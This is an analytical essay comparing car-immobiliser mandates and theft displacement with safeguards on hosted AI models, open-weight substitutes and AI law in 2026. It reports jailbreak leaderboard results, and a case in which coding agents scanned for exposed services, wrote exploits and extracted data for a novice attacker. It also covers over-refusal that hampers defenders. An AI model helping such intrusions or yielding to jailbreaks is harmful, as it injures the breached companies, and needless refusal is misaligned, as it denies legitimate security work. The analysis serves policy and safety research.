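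Unprotected cars in Western Australia had a theft rate of 109.9, compared with 140.1 for unprotected cars in the rest of Australia. If the law had pushed many thieves towards unprotected cars, the Western Australian rate should have been unusually high. The uncounted voluntary devices may account for some of the difference, but these figures show no sign of heavy displacement. Total thefts in Western Australia fell from April 1998, while every other state reported an increase. The compulsory scheme began over a year later, so it cannot have started the fall.

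The share of stolen cars that police recovered fell from 92 per cent in 1997–98 to 77 per cent in early 2001. Potter and Thomas infer that the law stopped joyriders, who abandon cars, more than professionals, who keep or dismantle them. But their own figures for 2000 include a result that does not fit this inference, since 93 per cent of stolen cars with an approved immobiliser were recovered, compared with 86 per cent of those without one. The fall in recoveries may also partly reflect the shorter time police had had to find the most recently stolen cars.

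Winnipeg, in Manitoba, Canada, had the highest rate of vehicle theft in North America from 2003 to 2007. Most thieves were teenage joyriders. They favoured Chrysler models from the early 1990s, and a Plymouth Voyager of that age had a 1 in 7 chance of being stolen each year. The public insurer offered free immobilisers to owners of the models most at risk, and 63,000 vehicles received one. This was not enough, according to the Manitoba Auto Theft Task Force's *The Winnipeg Auto Theft Suppression Strategy* (2009), because a thief who failed to start one Dodge Caravan could find another down the street.

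From September 2007 Manitoba refused to register the most at-risk vehicles without an immobiliser. By then thieves had begun to change targets. In 2003–05 all ten of the most at-risk models came from Chrysler, but the 2007 list had no Chryslers and seven entries from General Motors. Experienced thieves had learned to defeat the factory immobilisers in many of the newly targeted vehicles, and they taught their friends. The province put the newly targeted vehicles on a second compulsory list in September 2008.

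The Task Force then found no serious displacement to the remaining models. It attributes this to their being a mixture of uncommon types, so a thief who learned to steal one would have few chances to use the skill. By April 2009 the rate of completed thefts was 76 per cent below its 2004 level, and burglary and robbery had also fallen.

Not all of that fall can be attributed to immobilisers. Probation officers and police were also checking on about 200 young offenders, with daily visits and a phone call every three hours, and thefts rose on days when more of the 50 most active offenders were free. Thefts had already fallen by 29 per cent in 2007, although the compulsory rule started only that September. The Task Force was also describing its own work in an award application.

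Retrofitting an immobiliser to an existing Canadian car cost about $400, according to *Reducing Winnipeg's Vehicle Theft*, a presentation on the strategy, compared with at most €50 for installation in a Dutch factory. Manitoba limited the cost by starting with the car models that thieves preferred.

### The United States without a mandate

American manufacturers also fitted immobilisers to their most-stolen models first. A 1984 law required them to mark the parts of high-theft models with identifying numbers, and they had an incentive to fit immobilisers because an effective anti-theft device could exempt a model. General Motors began fitting them in 1986 and had them in nearly all of its highest-risk models by 1994.

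Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, compared those models with similar ones that did not get the device, pairing the Chevrolet Camaro with the Ford Mustang, for example. The data cover 141,385 thefts of new cars between 1983 and 1995. The average theft rate among the General Motors models fell 78 per cent, from 9.53 per 1,000 cars in 1983–88 to 2.09 in 1992–95. The comparison group's rate fell from 4.46 to 4.30. Relative to that group, the General Motors rate fell 77 per cent, which Farrell rounds to 80.

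That is strong evidence that the device protected the cars that had it, but weaker evidence that it reduced net theft. The data count only cars stolen in their model year, so they would not include a ten-year-old Camaro stolen instead. The theft rate in the comparison group also rose from 3.98 in 1987 to 5.64 in 1991 before falling back. Some of that rise may be displacement, but car theft was climbing nationally at the time. Farrell thinks theft was probably displaced to Chryslers and Hondas, whose theft rates increased as General Motors and Ford protected their riskiest models. By 1994 Chrysler made a quarter of all new vehicles stolen. Farrell expects such displacement to fade as easy targets run out.

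Farrell goes further and credits immobilisers with the whole fall in American vehicle theft, about 80 per cent between 1990 and 2020. Morgan and colleagues, however, doubt that a device in so few cars could have reversed the trend in the early 1990s. Farrell answers that the earliest devices went into the cars thieves stole most. That could explain why coverage figures understate the early effect, but thefts of unprotected cars were also falling in Britain in those years. Immobilisers probably caused much of the American decline, but the matched comparison cannot establish that they caused all of it.

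Without a mandate, some manufacturers kept selling unprotected cars. Only 26 per cent of Hyundai and Kia's 2015 models had an immobiliser as standard, compared with 96 per cent of other companies' models, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025). The institute found that American insurance claims for theft of the two makes were close to the national average before 2020. They then climbed, partly because social media videos showed how to steal the cars. Among the vehicles that later qualified for a software fix, theft claims in some months exceeded an annual rate of 37 per 1,000 insured vehicles, while the average for all makes stayed below 3.

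The cars had been just as easy to steal in 2019, so the missing immobiliser attracted thieves only once they knew about it. Because the claims data do not identify the thieves, they cannot show how much of the rise was displacement and how much came from newcomers to car theft.

Hyundai and Kia began offering the fix in February 2023. An updated car locked with the key fob will start only with the key in the ignition. The institute compared updated and non-updated cars in 2023 and 2024, allowing for differences in model, location and driver. Theft claims were 46 per cent lower for updated cars, and claims for theft of the whole vehicle were 52 per cent lower. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* reported larger differences, of 53 and 64 per cent, from an earlier evaluation.

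The gap narrowed because thefts of non-updated cars fell as well. By December 2024 theft claims for all the eligible cars, updated or not, were about 70 per cent below their mid-2023 peak, although only 41 per cent of the eligible Hyundais had the update. Thieves may have lost interest in both makes once many attempts failed, or the fashion for stealing them may have passed. Strong reports in *Car Thefts Dropped 23 Percent with Hyundai Elantra Most Stolen* that American vehicle thefts fell by another 23 per cent in 2025, to 659,880, but that the Hyundai Elantra was still the most-stolen model.

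### Hidden devices and recognisable gaps

LoJack, a transmitter that lets police track a stolen car, is the best-known example of a hidden device that also protects cars without one. The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied its spread through American cities in the 1990s and concluded that it reduced vehicle theft overall, even though fewer than 2 per cent of registered vehicles typically had it five years after it entered a market.

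Even such a small share can matter because some thieves steal many cars. If 2 per cent of cars have a transmitter and a thief cannot tell which, the chance of taking at least one of them in n thefts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2 per cent for one theft, 18 per cent for ten and 87 per cent for a hundred. The same odds apply to a workshop that dismantles stolen cars, and one tracked car can lead police to the whole business. Because thieves cannot tell which cars to avoid, they can reduce the risk only by stealing fewer.

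Morgan and colleagues, who summarise this research, raise some doubts. Vehicle theft had peaked before LoJack arrived in four of the ten states that had it by 1994, and in Miami it kept rising for several years after LoJack arrived. Boston fits the theory better, since vehicle theft there fell from 1986, the year LoJack was introduced, while violence kept rising until 1991.

In Mexico, LoJack was publicised and fitted only to a specific model of car, so thieves knew which cars had it. Thefts of that model fell in the state that had the scheme but rose in neighbouring states, where the model had no transmitter. The same technology therefore displaced theft once thieves could recognise the protected cars.

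An immobiliser is also hidden, but it protects other cars less than LoJack does, because a thief who picks a car with an immobiliser can try the next one, while picking a car with a LoJack transmitter may lead to prison. If a share s of cars has immobilisers and the thief cannot tell which, finding a car without one takes 1/(1 − s) attempts on average. That is 1.3 attempts when a quarter of cars have one, 2 at half, 5 at 80 per cent and 10 at 90 per cent. Hidden immobilisers therefore do little for unprotected cars until coverage is high, which may partly explain why theft fell so widely after coverage passed the halfway point.

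Failed attempts show up in the records. In Winnipeg, attempted thefts rose until 2008 even as completed thefts fell. Updated Hyundais and Kias had 50 per cent more vandalism claims than non-updated ones, probably because thieves broke in and then could not start them. The update came with a window sticker to warn thieves off, but evidently many did not notice or believe it.

When thieves can recognise an unprotected car, though, they need only one attempt, however high the coverage. They can often tell from the car's age, and van Ours and Vollaard point out that Dutch number plates make this easy to work out. Car models with a known weakness, such as Winnipeg's Chryslers and the Hyundais and Kias, are even easier to recognise.

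Dutch houses offer a comparison. Since 1999 every new home in the Netherlands has had to have burglary-resistant doors and windows. In a separate study, *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, van Ours and Vollaard estimate that the rule cut burglary in new homes by 26 per cent, from 1.1 to 0.8 per cent a year. Their results suggest that burglars also avoided older homes right beside the new ones, and they found no shift to bicycle theft or theft from cars. The overall effect on older homes was ambiguous. A plausible reason for the difference from cars is that new homes stand in groups, so a burglar who gives up on a new estate also leaves the old houses next to it, whereas old cars are parked among new ones on almost every street.

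### Stolen keys and electronic workarounds

Thieves who still wanted a protected car first stole its key, and Morgan and colleagues note that some British offenders turned to burglary or robbery to get keys. By the time nine in ten cars in Western Australia had an immobiliser, thieves there were breaking into homes for the keys to newer cars, according to SBS's *GPS trackers to cut car theft in Perth*.

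South Australian police records for 2000, which Potter and Thomas examined, allow a rough estimate of how much extra key theft immobilisers caused. For cars with one common but weak type of immobiliser, thieves had the key in at least 54 of 251 thefts, or 22 per cent. In 27 of the 54 they had broken into a home or business, and in six they had assaulted someone. For cars with the strongest common type, thieves had the key in more than half of thefts, but they took far fewer of these cars, 19 per 10,000 against 50. That puts key thefts at about 10 per 10,000 strongly protected cars (half of 19) and about 11 per 10,000 weakly protected ones (22 per cent of 50). On these figures, stronger immobilisers mainly prevented thefts without the key and did not clearly add to key theft. The estimate is loose because many of the police reports did not record how the thief started the car.

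Weak immobilisers did much less to prevent theft. In the rest of Australia, cars built after 1991 had a theft rate of 29.0 per 10,000 if their immobiliser met the national standard, 52.8 if it fell short and 47.8 if they had none. A model's popularity also affects its theft rate, so these figures don't show that a weak immobiliser was worse than none. Thieves took one version of the Holden Commodore more than twice as often as the Toyota Lexcen, which was the same car with the same immobiliser and a different badge.

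Purely electronic methods of defeating good immobilisers took much longer to appear. Van Ours and Vollaard report that immobilisers meeting the European rules were almost impossible to defeat in their first years, and that thieves needed about ten years to find a way to take over the car's electronics. Even then, the method required preparation and technical knowledge, so it suited professionals better than joyriders. Manufacturers were also improving their systems, and Farrell counts six generations of immobiliser standards in Britain between 1993 and 2014.

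By 2015, keyless theft, in which a thief starts a car electronically without its key, was a known problem in Britain, and the equipment and instructions were available online. Morgan and colleagues expected problems if the knowledge spread from experienced offenders to casual ones. Vehicle thefts in England and Wales rose by 3 per cent in the year to June 2015, the first increase in two decades. Most of the increase came from scooters and motorcycles, which thieves can carry away without starting.

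Farrell cites official statistics showing that the car theft rate in England and Wales was 86 per cent lower in 2023 than at its 1992 peak. This figure does not separate keyless theft from other methods, and it could hide an increase among expensive new cars. But it suggests that electronic workarounds have not made theft as easy for casual thieves as it was when they could hot-wire cars.

### Conditions for limited displacement

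Displacement was smallest where thieves ran out of substitutes that suited their skills and purposes. The overall share of protected vehicles is an imperfect guide to displacement. After 63,000 voluntary immobiliser installations in Winnipeg, enough unprotected Dodge Caravans remained for thieves to carry on as before, and high coverage across the American market did not help owners of Hyundais and Kias once instructions for stealing them had spread. The vehicles that Manitoba left unprotected, by contrast, were too varied to be worth learning about. Unprotected vehicles allow more displacement when they are numerous, alike and easy to recognise than when they are few, scattered and unfamiliar.

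The device also had to keep working until thieves gave up the habit. A joyrider who cannot steal cars for ten years grows out of it, which leaves fewer experienced thieves to teach the next group. Where experienced thieves remain, a workaround can spread quickly, as it did in Winnipeg.

Even the successful measures worked less well on determined thieves. Rick Brown's 2015 review of 16 immobiliser studies, which Farrell quotes, found that theft mostly fell more for cars that police later recovered than for cars that disappeared. In Britain, the share of stolen cars that were never recovered also grew after the steering lock was introduced, though Webb notes that some of those cases were insurance fraud.

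Protecting the existing vehicles also required an authority that could find them. West Germany set a deadline for every car on the road, Western Australia applied its requirement when a car changed hands, and Manitoba enforced its own by refusing registration. All three could do this because cars are registered to known owners.

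## What safeguards on hosted AI models stop, and what the law requires

A safeguard mandate can displace only the misuse that safeguards block, because someone who gets what they want from a hosted model has no reason to look for another. How much misuse hosted safeguards block depends on the company that runs the model, and more on the kind of help the user wants. No law in force in late 2026 sets a level of protection for AI models the way the immobiliser rules did for cars.

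### One request through the layers

Suppose someone asks a hosted model to help break into a company's network and copy its customer records. The first obstacle is the model's refusal training, which works well on blunt requests. In FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, every model tested declined almost all undisguised questions about chemical weapons and explosives. But a tester hired to probe the company's defences will ask for much the same help as a criminal, and the model cannot check who has permission because it has only the conversation to go on.

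If the model starts to comply with a harmful request, a filter may still stop the answer. A provider can check the request and the answer, as well as the model's intermediate reasoning (which users may never see) and signals from inside the model. Filters can miss a harmful purpose that emerges only over a long conversation, and stricter filters block more legitimate work.

Account monitoring looks for patterns that no single message reveals, but it takes time. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign that had used its coding agent to target roughly thirty organisations. By then the attackers, who Anthropic believes were sponsored by the Chinese state, had succeeded in a small number of cases.

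The provider can then ban the account, though the user may open another or take over someone else's. A milder response is to send risky requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with some requests to Claude Fable 5. This helps only if the weaker model isn't good enough for the task, and it may be good enough for an ordinary break-in.

Developers combine these layers so that one can catch what another misses, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls defence-in-depth. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail on different requests. If three layers each miss 20 per cent of harmful requests, 0.8 per cent (0.2³) get past all three when the misses are independent, but 20 per cent do when every layer misses the same requests. The network break-in is closer to the second case, since no layer can easily detect whether the user has the company's permission.

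### How much protection varies between companies

In July 2026 FAR.AI measured how hard these safeguards are to defeat at four companies. It assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. It then built 1,500 jailbreaks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A computer generated 1,000 of the jailbreaks by combining techniques at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. FAR.AI tried each jailbreak on a small sample of requests and carried forward those that worked at least half the time. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in a domain in the final round.

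| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's jailbreaks worked against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and nearly half worked against Gemini. The figures for Claude and GPT are lower bounds. When 1,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, so a random search would probably cost at least $14,000 and could cost far more.

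Protection also varied by domain within the same model. A universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 cost $24 to find, but the expert's set produced none in biology, where it had produced ten against the previous version, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3, or worse. The full report gives $58 as the cost of a Grok jailbreak that works in at least one domain. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates this by saying that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain.

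The ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts, which assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The automatic graders missed about 24 per cent of successful answers in a check against human judgement, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. These cost more to run but can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. The test scored answers to individual requests, so it gives little idea of what a provider would do about an account that kept sending them.

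Because of this spread, FAR.AI warns that a blocked attacker could try other models. It adds that some attackers may settle for something less severe or be noticed first, but that safety would still depend greatly on the weakest frontier model available to them. The tests did not follow any real attackers, so it is an assumption, though a reasonable one, that they would switch models.

If it is right, the easiest substitute for a well-protected hosted model may be a poorly protected one, which a mandate could fix. The same results suggest that a mandate set at this level would change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, much as Canada's immobiliser rule changed little for the 80 per cent of new vehicles that already had the device. Its direct effect would be to raise the others to that standard.

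### An intrusion that safeguards barely interrupted

In early 2026, a novice broke into at least 14 companies using two coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models did best in that comparison. He ran the agents on a server he had taken over. The server's owner found his working files and gave them to OALABS, a security research group. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 recorded sessions, in which Anthropic's Opus 4.5 raised nine policy violations in total and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex raised one.

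Most of these flags came late, when the attacker asked how to make money from data he had already stolen, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). He usually got the help anyway. He gave vague instructions, and Claude looked for exposed services, wrote the code to exploit them and extracted the data. The logs do not show whether he made any money.

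A ban might not have stopped him for long, because he was using a Claude installation stolen from a software developer and had other stolen installations in reserve.

Ten flags in 1,000 sessions is not a reliable estimate of how often safeguards block misuse in general. The stolen installation also contained the developer's own earlier sessions, so some of the total may have been harmless. The logs came to light because a careless attacker succeeded, and people who give up after a refusal seldom leave such a record. Both models were also at least a generation old by the time OALABS published. But in this case the safeguards blocked almost nothing, so the attacker had no need to switch to an open-weight model. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes logs from other hackers, which suggest that he was not unusual in relying on hosted models.

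The same companies do so well in FAR.AI's test and so badly here partly because of newer models and partly because of the choice of requests. For half of its test set, FAR.AI sought technical requests that would be hard to pass off as innocent, and in the other half the harmful intent was plain. An intrusion, by contrast, consists largely of steps that hired security testers also take. Safeguards therefore seem to work best when a request is dangerous whoever makes it, such as a request for a chemical weapon recipe, and worst when the harm depends on who is asking.

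FAR.AI also notes that developers have put most of their effort into safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the strongest safeguards it tested followed more than a year of work. Hosted safeguards are likely to block misuse involving mass-casualty weapons more reliably than everyday hacking, so a mandate could displace more of the weapons-related misuse.

Stricter safeguards against hacking would stop more criminals but also more defenders. OALABS triggered several of Claude's policy blocks while building a tool to read the attacker's logs. Its editor opposes broader refusals, partly because an attacker could probably do the same work with a less restrictive model such as China's open-weight Kimi, though OALABS did not test this.

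Some legitimate users do switch to open-weight models, though. After an OpenAI evaluation caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company's responders moved to the open-weight GLM-5.2. According to Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm*, restrictive safeguards had got in the defenders' way, and GLM-5.2 helped them analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. FAR.AI also used open-weight models to rate its harmful test requests because hosted ones kept refusing.

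### What the law requires in late 2026

Among these rules, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to have safeguards. Under activeMind.legal's copy of *Article 55*, providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) must test them against attack, "assess and mitigate" the risks they pose across the Union, and report serious incidents.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can obtain access to a model, require the provider to reduce a risk, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

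The provider must reduce the risk, not just write plans to do so. But the article does not specify which safeguards would be enough, or how determined an attacker a model must withstand. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers follow a code of practice, and its AI Office discusses their methods with them. That leaves a lot to the judgement of an office that may be too small for the work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

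The AI Act does not exempt open-weight models from the duties on systemic risk. A table in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that free open-source models are exempt from some paperwork, but not from the duty to evaluate a model and mitigate its risks.

A newer European rule defines specific forbidden outputs instead of a process for managing risk. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

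American state laws build on companies' voluntary policies for managing severe risks from their models. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a policy of this kind, follow it and report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Under both laws the developer chooses its own safeguards, so a company with a modest policy can comply by carrying it out. Neither law exempts open-weight models or prohibits developers from releasing weights.

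Federal policy relies on developers' cooperation. The consultancy EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises the executive order of 2 June 2026, which aims to promote innovation and reduce regulation. The order also calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models before release. Officials could use this access to find a weakness, but a voluntary framework does not oblige the developer to fix it. Early access would matter most for open-weight models, because developers cannot withdraw them after release.

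In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to set up internal controls for cyber, biological, chemical and other risks, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that the controls work. The accord creates no new legal requirement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although Trump called it morally binding.

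The companies have since promised to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord's four layers of control include no separate terms for open-weight models. All six signatories are American, so the accord does not bind the Chinese developers of Kimi and GLM.

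### What a testable standard would have to specify

A manufacturer could find out before selling a car whether its immobiliser was legal. The European directive described the kind of attack the device had to resist, and a laboratory could test a sample. UN rules on immobilisers even specify a minimum of 50,000 possible electronic codes. Nobody can yet test a frontier model against a legal specification of that kind.

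FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is a draft of what one might look like. It requires that no known or easily found jailbreak from a set of common techniques should reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make it a condition of public purchasing. As a law, it would need a precise meaning for "easily found", "reliably" and "usable", and FAR.AI's own test shows what that involves:

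| What the rule must fix | FAR.AI's choice | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Four kinds of weapon threat, and cyberattacks | Leaves out fraud and sexual images, among others |
| Test requests | 360, in equal numbers per domain | Developers could tune a model to a published list |
| Harmful answer | Relevant, usable and containing at least half of the expected harmful content | Graders can miss harmful answers, and do not check accuracy |
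| Attacker | Fixed attacks built from 67 techniques | Leaves out attacks that adapt to the model |
| Failure | A jailbreak works on at least 75% of a domain's requests | Less reliable jailbreaks do not count |

The 75 per cent threshold keeps a few badly graded answers from deciding the result, but it suits some harms better than others. A jailbreak that worked on 60 per cent of requests would not count as universal, but it could still be dangerous because a person trying to make a biological weapon may need only a handful of correct answers.

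The test also contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would pass. Car makers had a strong incentive to build immobilisers that let owners drive their cars, but an AI company threatened with a fine may prefer a model that refuses too much. A legal standard would also need a set of legitimate requests, such as those from hired security testers and biology teachers, and a limit on how many of these requests a model may refuse.

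A mandatory standard would also have to change often. Good immobilisers resisted electronic attack for about ten years, so a fixed specification stayed useful. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 and its successor about two weeks apart and found a different pattern of weaknesses in each. FAR.AI intends to revise the standard as attacks and defences develop, and it keeps some attacks secret. A government that adopted the standard would need a testing body with the authority to revise it and to keep attacks secret, and would have to decide which model updates require a new test.

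Even then, the standard would suit only hosted models, which FAR.AI tested by sending them text. An open-weight model that passed every test at release could fail them all once a user retrained it.

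## How well an open-weight model replaces a protected one

A joyrider who cannot start a new car loses little by taking an old one, because either will get him home. Someone who gives up on a well-protected hosted model and uses an open-weight one may lose more, and how much more depends on the task. Most of the evidence concerns hacking, where several organisations have measured how far open-weight models lag in capability.

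### The capability lag in hacking

In a July 2026 study, AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with hosted models of different ages. It began with 70 short exercises in skills such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking codes. AISI graded the exercises by the experience a person would need. Eighteen were for a technical person who knew little about security, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each exercise.

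GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best hosted models of February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Its capability lag on these exercises was therefore four months. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

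AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the full 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a hosted model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking. The strongest hosted models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

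Open-weight models therefore seem further behind on long attacks than on short exercises. AISI treats this as weaker evidence, because it has few ranges and cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not follow a long plan. The ranges also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It also warns against applying the results beyond hacking.

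A skilled attacker who wants help with one step at a time depends mostly on the abilities that the short exercises measure. A novice who hands over the whole job depends on those that the longer exercises measure, and so would lose more by switching to an open-weight model. But the novice who broke into 14 companies in early 2026 used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. If the simulation is a fair guide, from June of that year an open-weight model could have helped him about as much as Opus 4.5 did.

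### Why estimates of the lag differ

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agrees with AISI's estimate of a four-month lag in hacking but puts the same model six months behind across all subjects. The research group Epoch AI instead found a longer lag in hacking than in general ability. Its hacking estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), is for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. Its estimate for general ability is in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). The shortest recent estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in December 2026.

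| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests cover | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking exercises | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All subjects | 6 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | The best since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
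| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

Some of the spread comes from when the lag is measured. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score and looks up when a hosted model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed. The lag is smallest on release day and grows daily until someone publishes better weights.

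The comparison also depends on which hosted models are counted. Raschka counts only publicly available ones and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Publicly available models are the right comparison for displacement, because a mandate cannot shift misuse away from a model that misusers never had access to.

The largest differences in the measured gap probably come from the tests. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview 80.1. A test on which every good model gets nearly full marks cannot reveal a gap, and developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate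 the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who run them often rely on outside companies to host the open-weight models, and those companies sometimes run them badly.

CAISI and Epoch AI also disagree about whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general. A cautious estimate of the lag is two to seven months, and the longer figures are more relevant to someone who wants a model to carry out an entire attack.

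### How a short lag can hide a large gap

If hosted models improve at a steady pace, their lead in months can be converted into a difference in ability. Researchers often measure ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a person would need. If that length doubles every D months and open-weight models trail by L months, hosted models can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts L at 4.4 and D at 5.5, which gives a ratio of 1.74. For hacking alone, The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research estimated both L and D at 5.7 months, which gives a ratio of 2.

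The gap between open-weight and protected models makes no difference for tasks short enough for both. Mozilla estimates that either kind can handle tasks under eight hours.

The conversion fails when hosted models improve suddenly. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's December comparison with a score of 368. Had it scored 500, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would still have been 93 days, because the calculation depends only on when a hosted model first reached Kimi's score of 337. The lag therefore doesn't measure how far ahead the best hosted model is.

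AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a jump of this kind. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly finished The Last Ones, never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

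An open-weight model exactly as good as GPT-5.6 Sol would have a short lag and would still fail on Zero Energy every time.

The security firm Irregular found a less clear-cut difference between the same two generations. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on tests against real software and hardware rose from 14 to 63 per cent for easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent for hard ones, and neither model solved any of the most difficult. AISI's result should also be discounted somewhat because the simulation had no security team, a setup error gave the models a head start, and AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, so members of the public would not get the same help.

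Right after a jump in capability, safeguards on hosted models protect something that open-weight models cannot yet replace, but that advantage may be brief. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish on its own. By September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) described strong abilities of the same kind in an open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai's own description, *GLM-5.3*, says the company made the model by further training the existing base of GLM-5.2, which more than doubled its results on tests of exploiting flaws.

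### Refusals and what a blocked user actually loses

Capability tests like these usually compare an open-weight model with a hosted model whose safeguards are partly or wholly off. A user blocked by safeguards faces a different choice, because the hosted model may be useless to them however capable it is.

The clearest example is the non-profit SaferAI's test of the open-weight model GLM-5.2, reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The tasks covered offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields, but it refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, so GLM-5.2 would have been more useful to a misuser on that test despite being the weaker model.

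CAISI's results are more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. But it helped with all ten exploit-building tasks, which stated no such purpose. This difference in wording may explain why CAISI's results differ from SaferAI's. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions, and in more detail, than the American models tested, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

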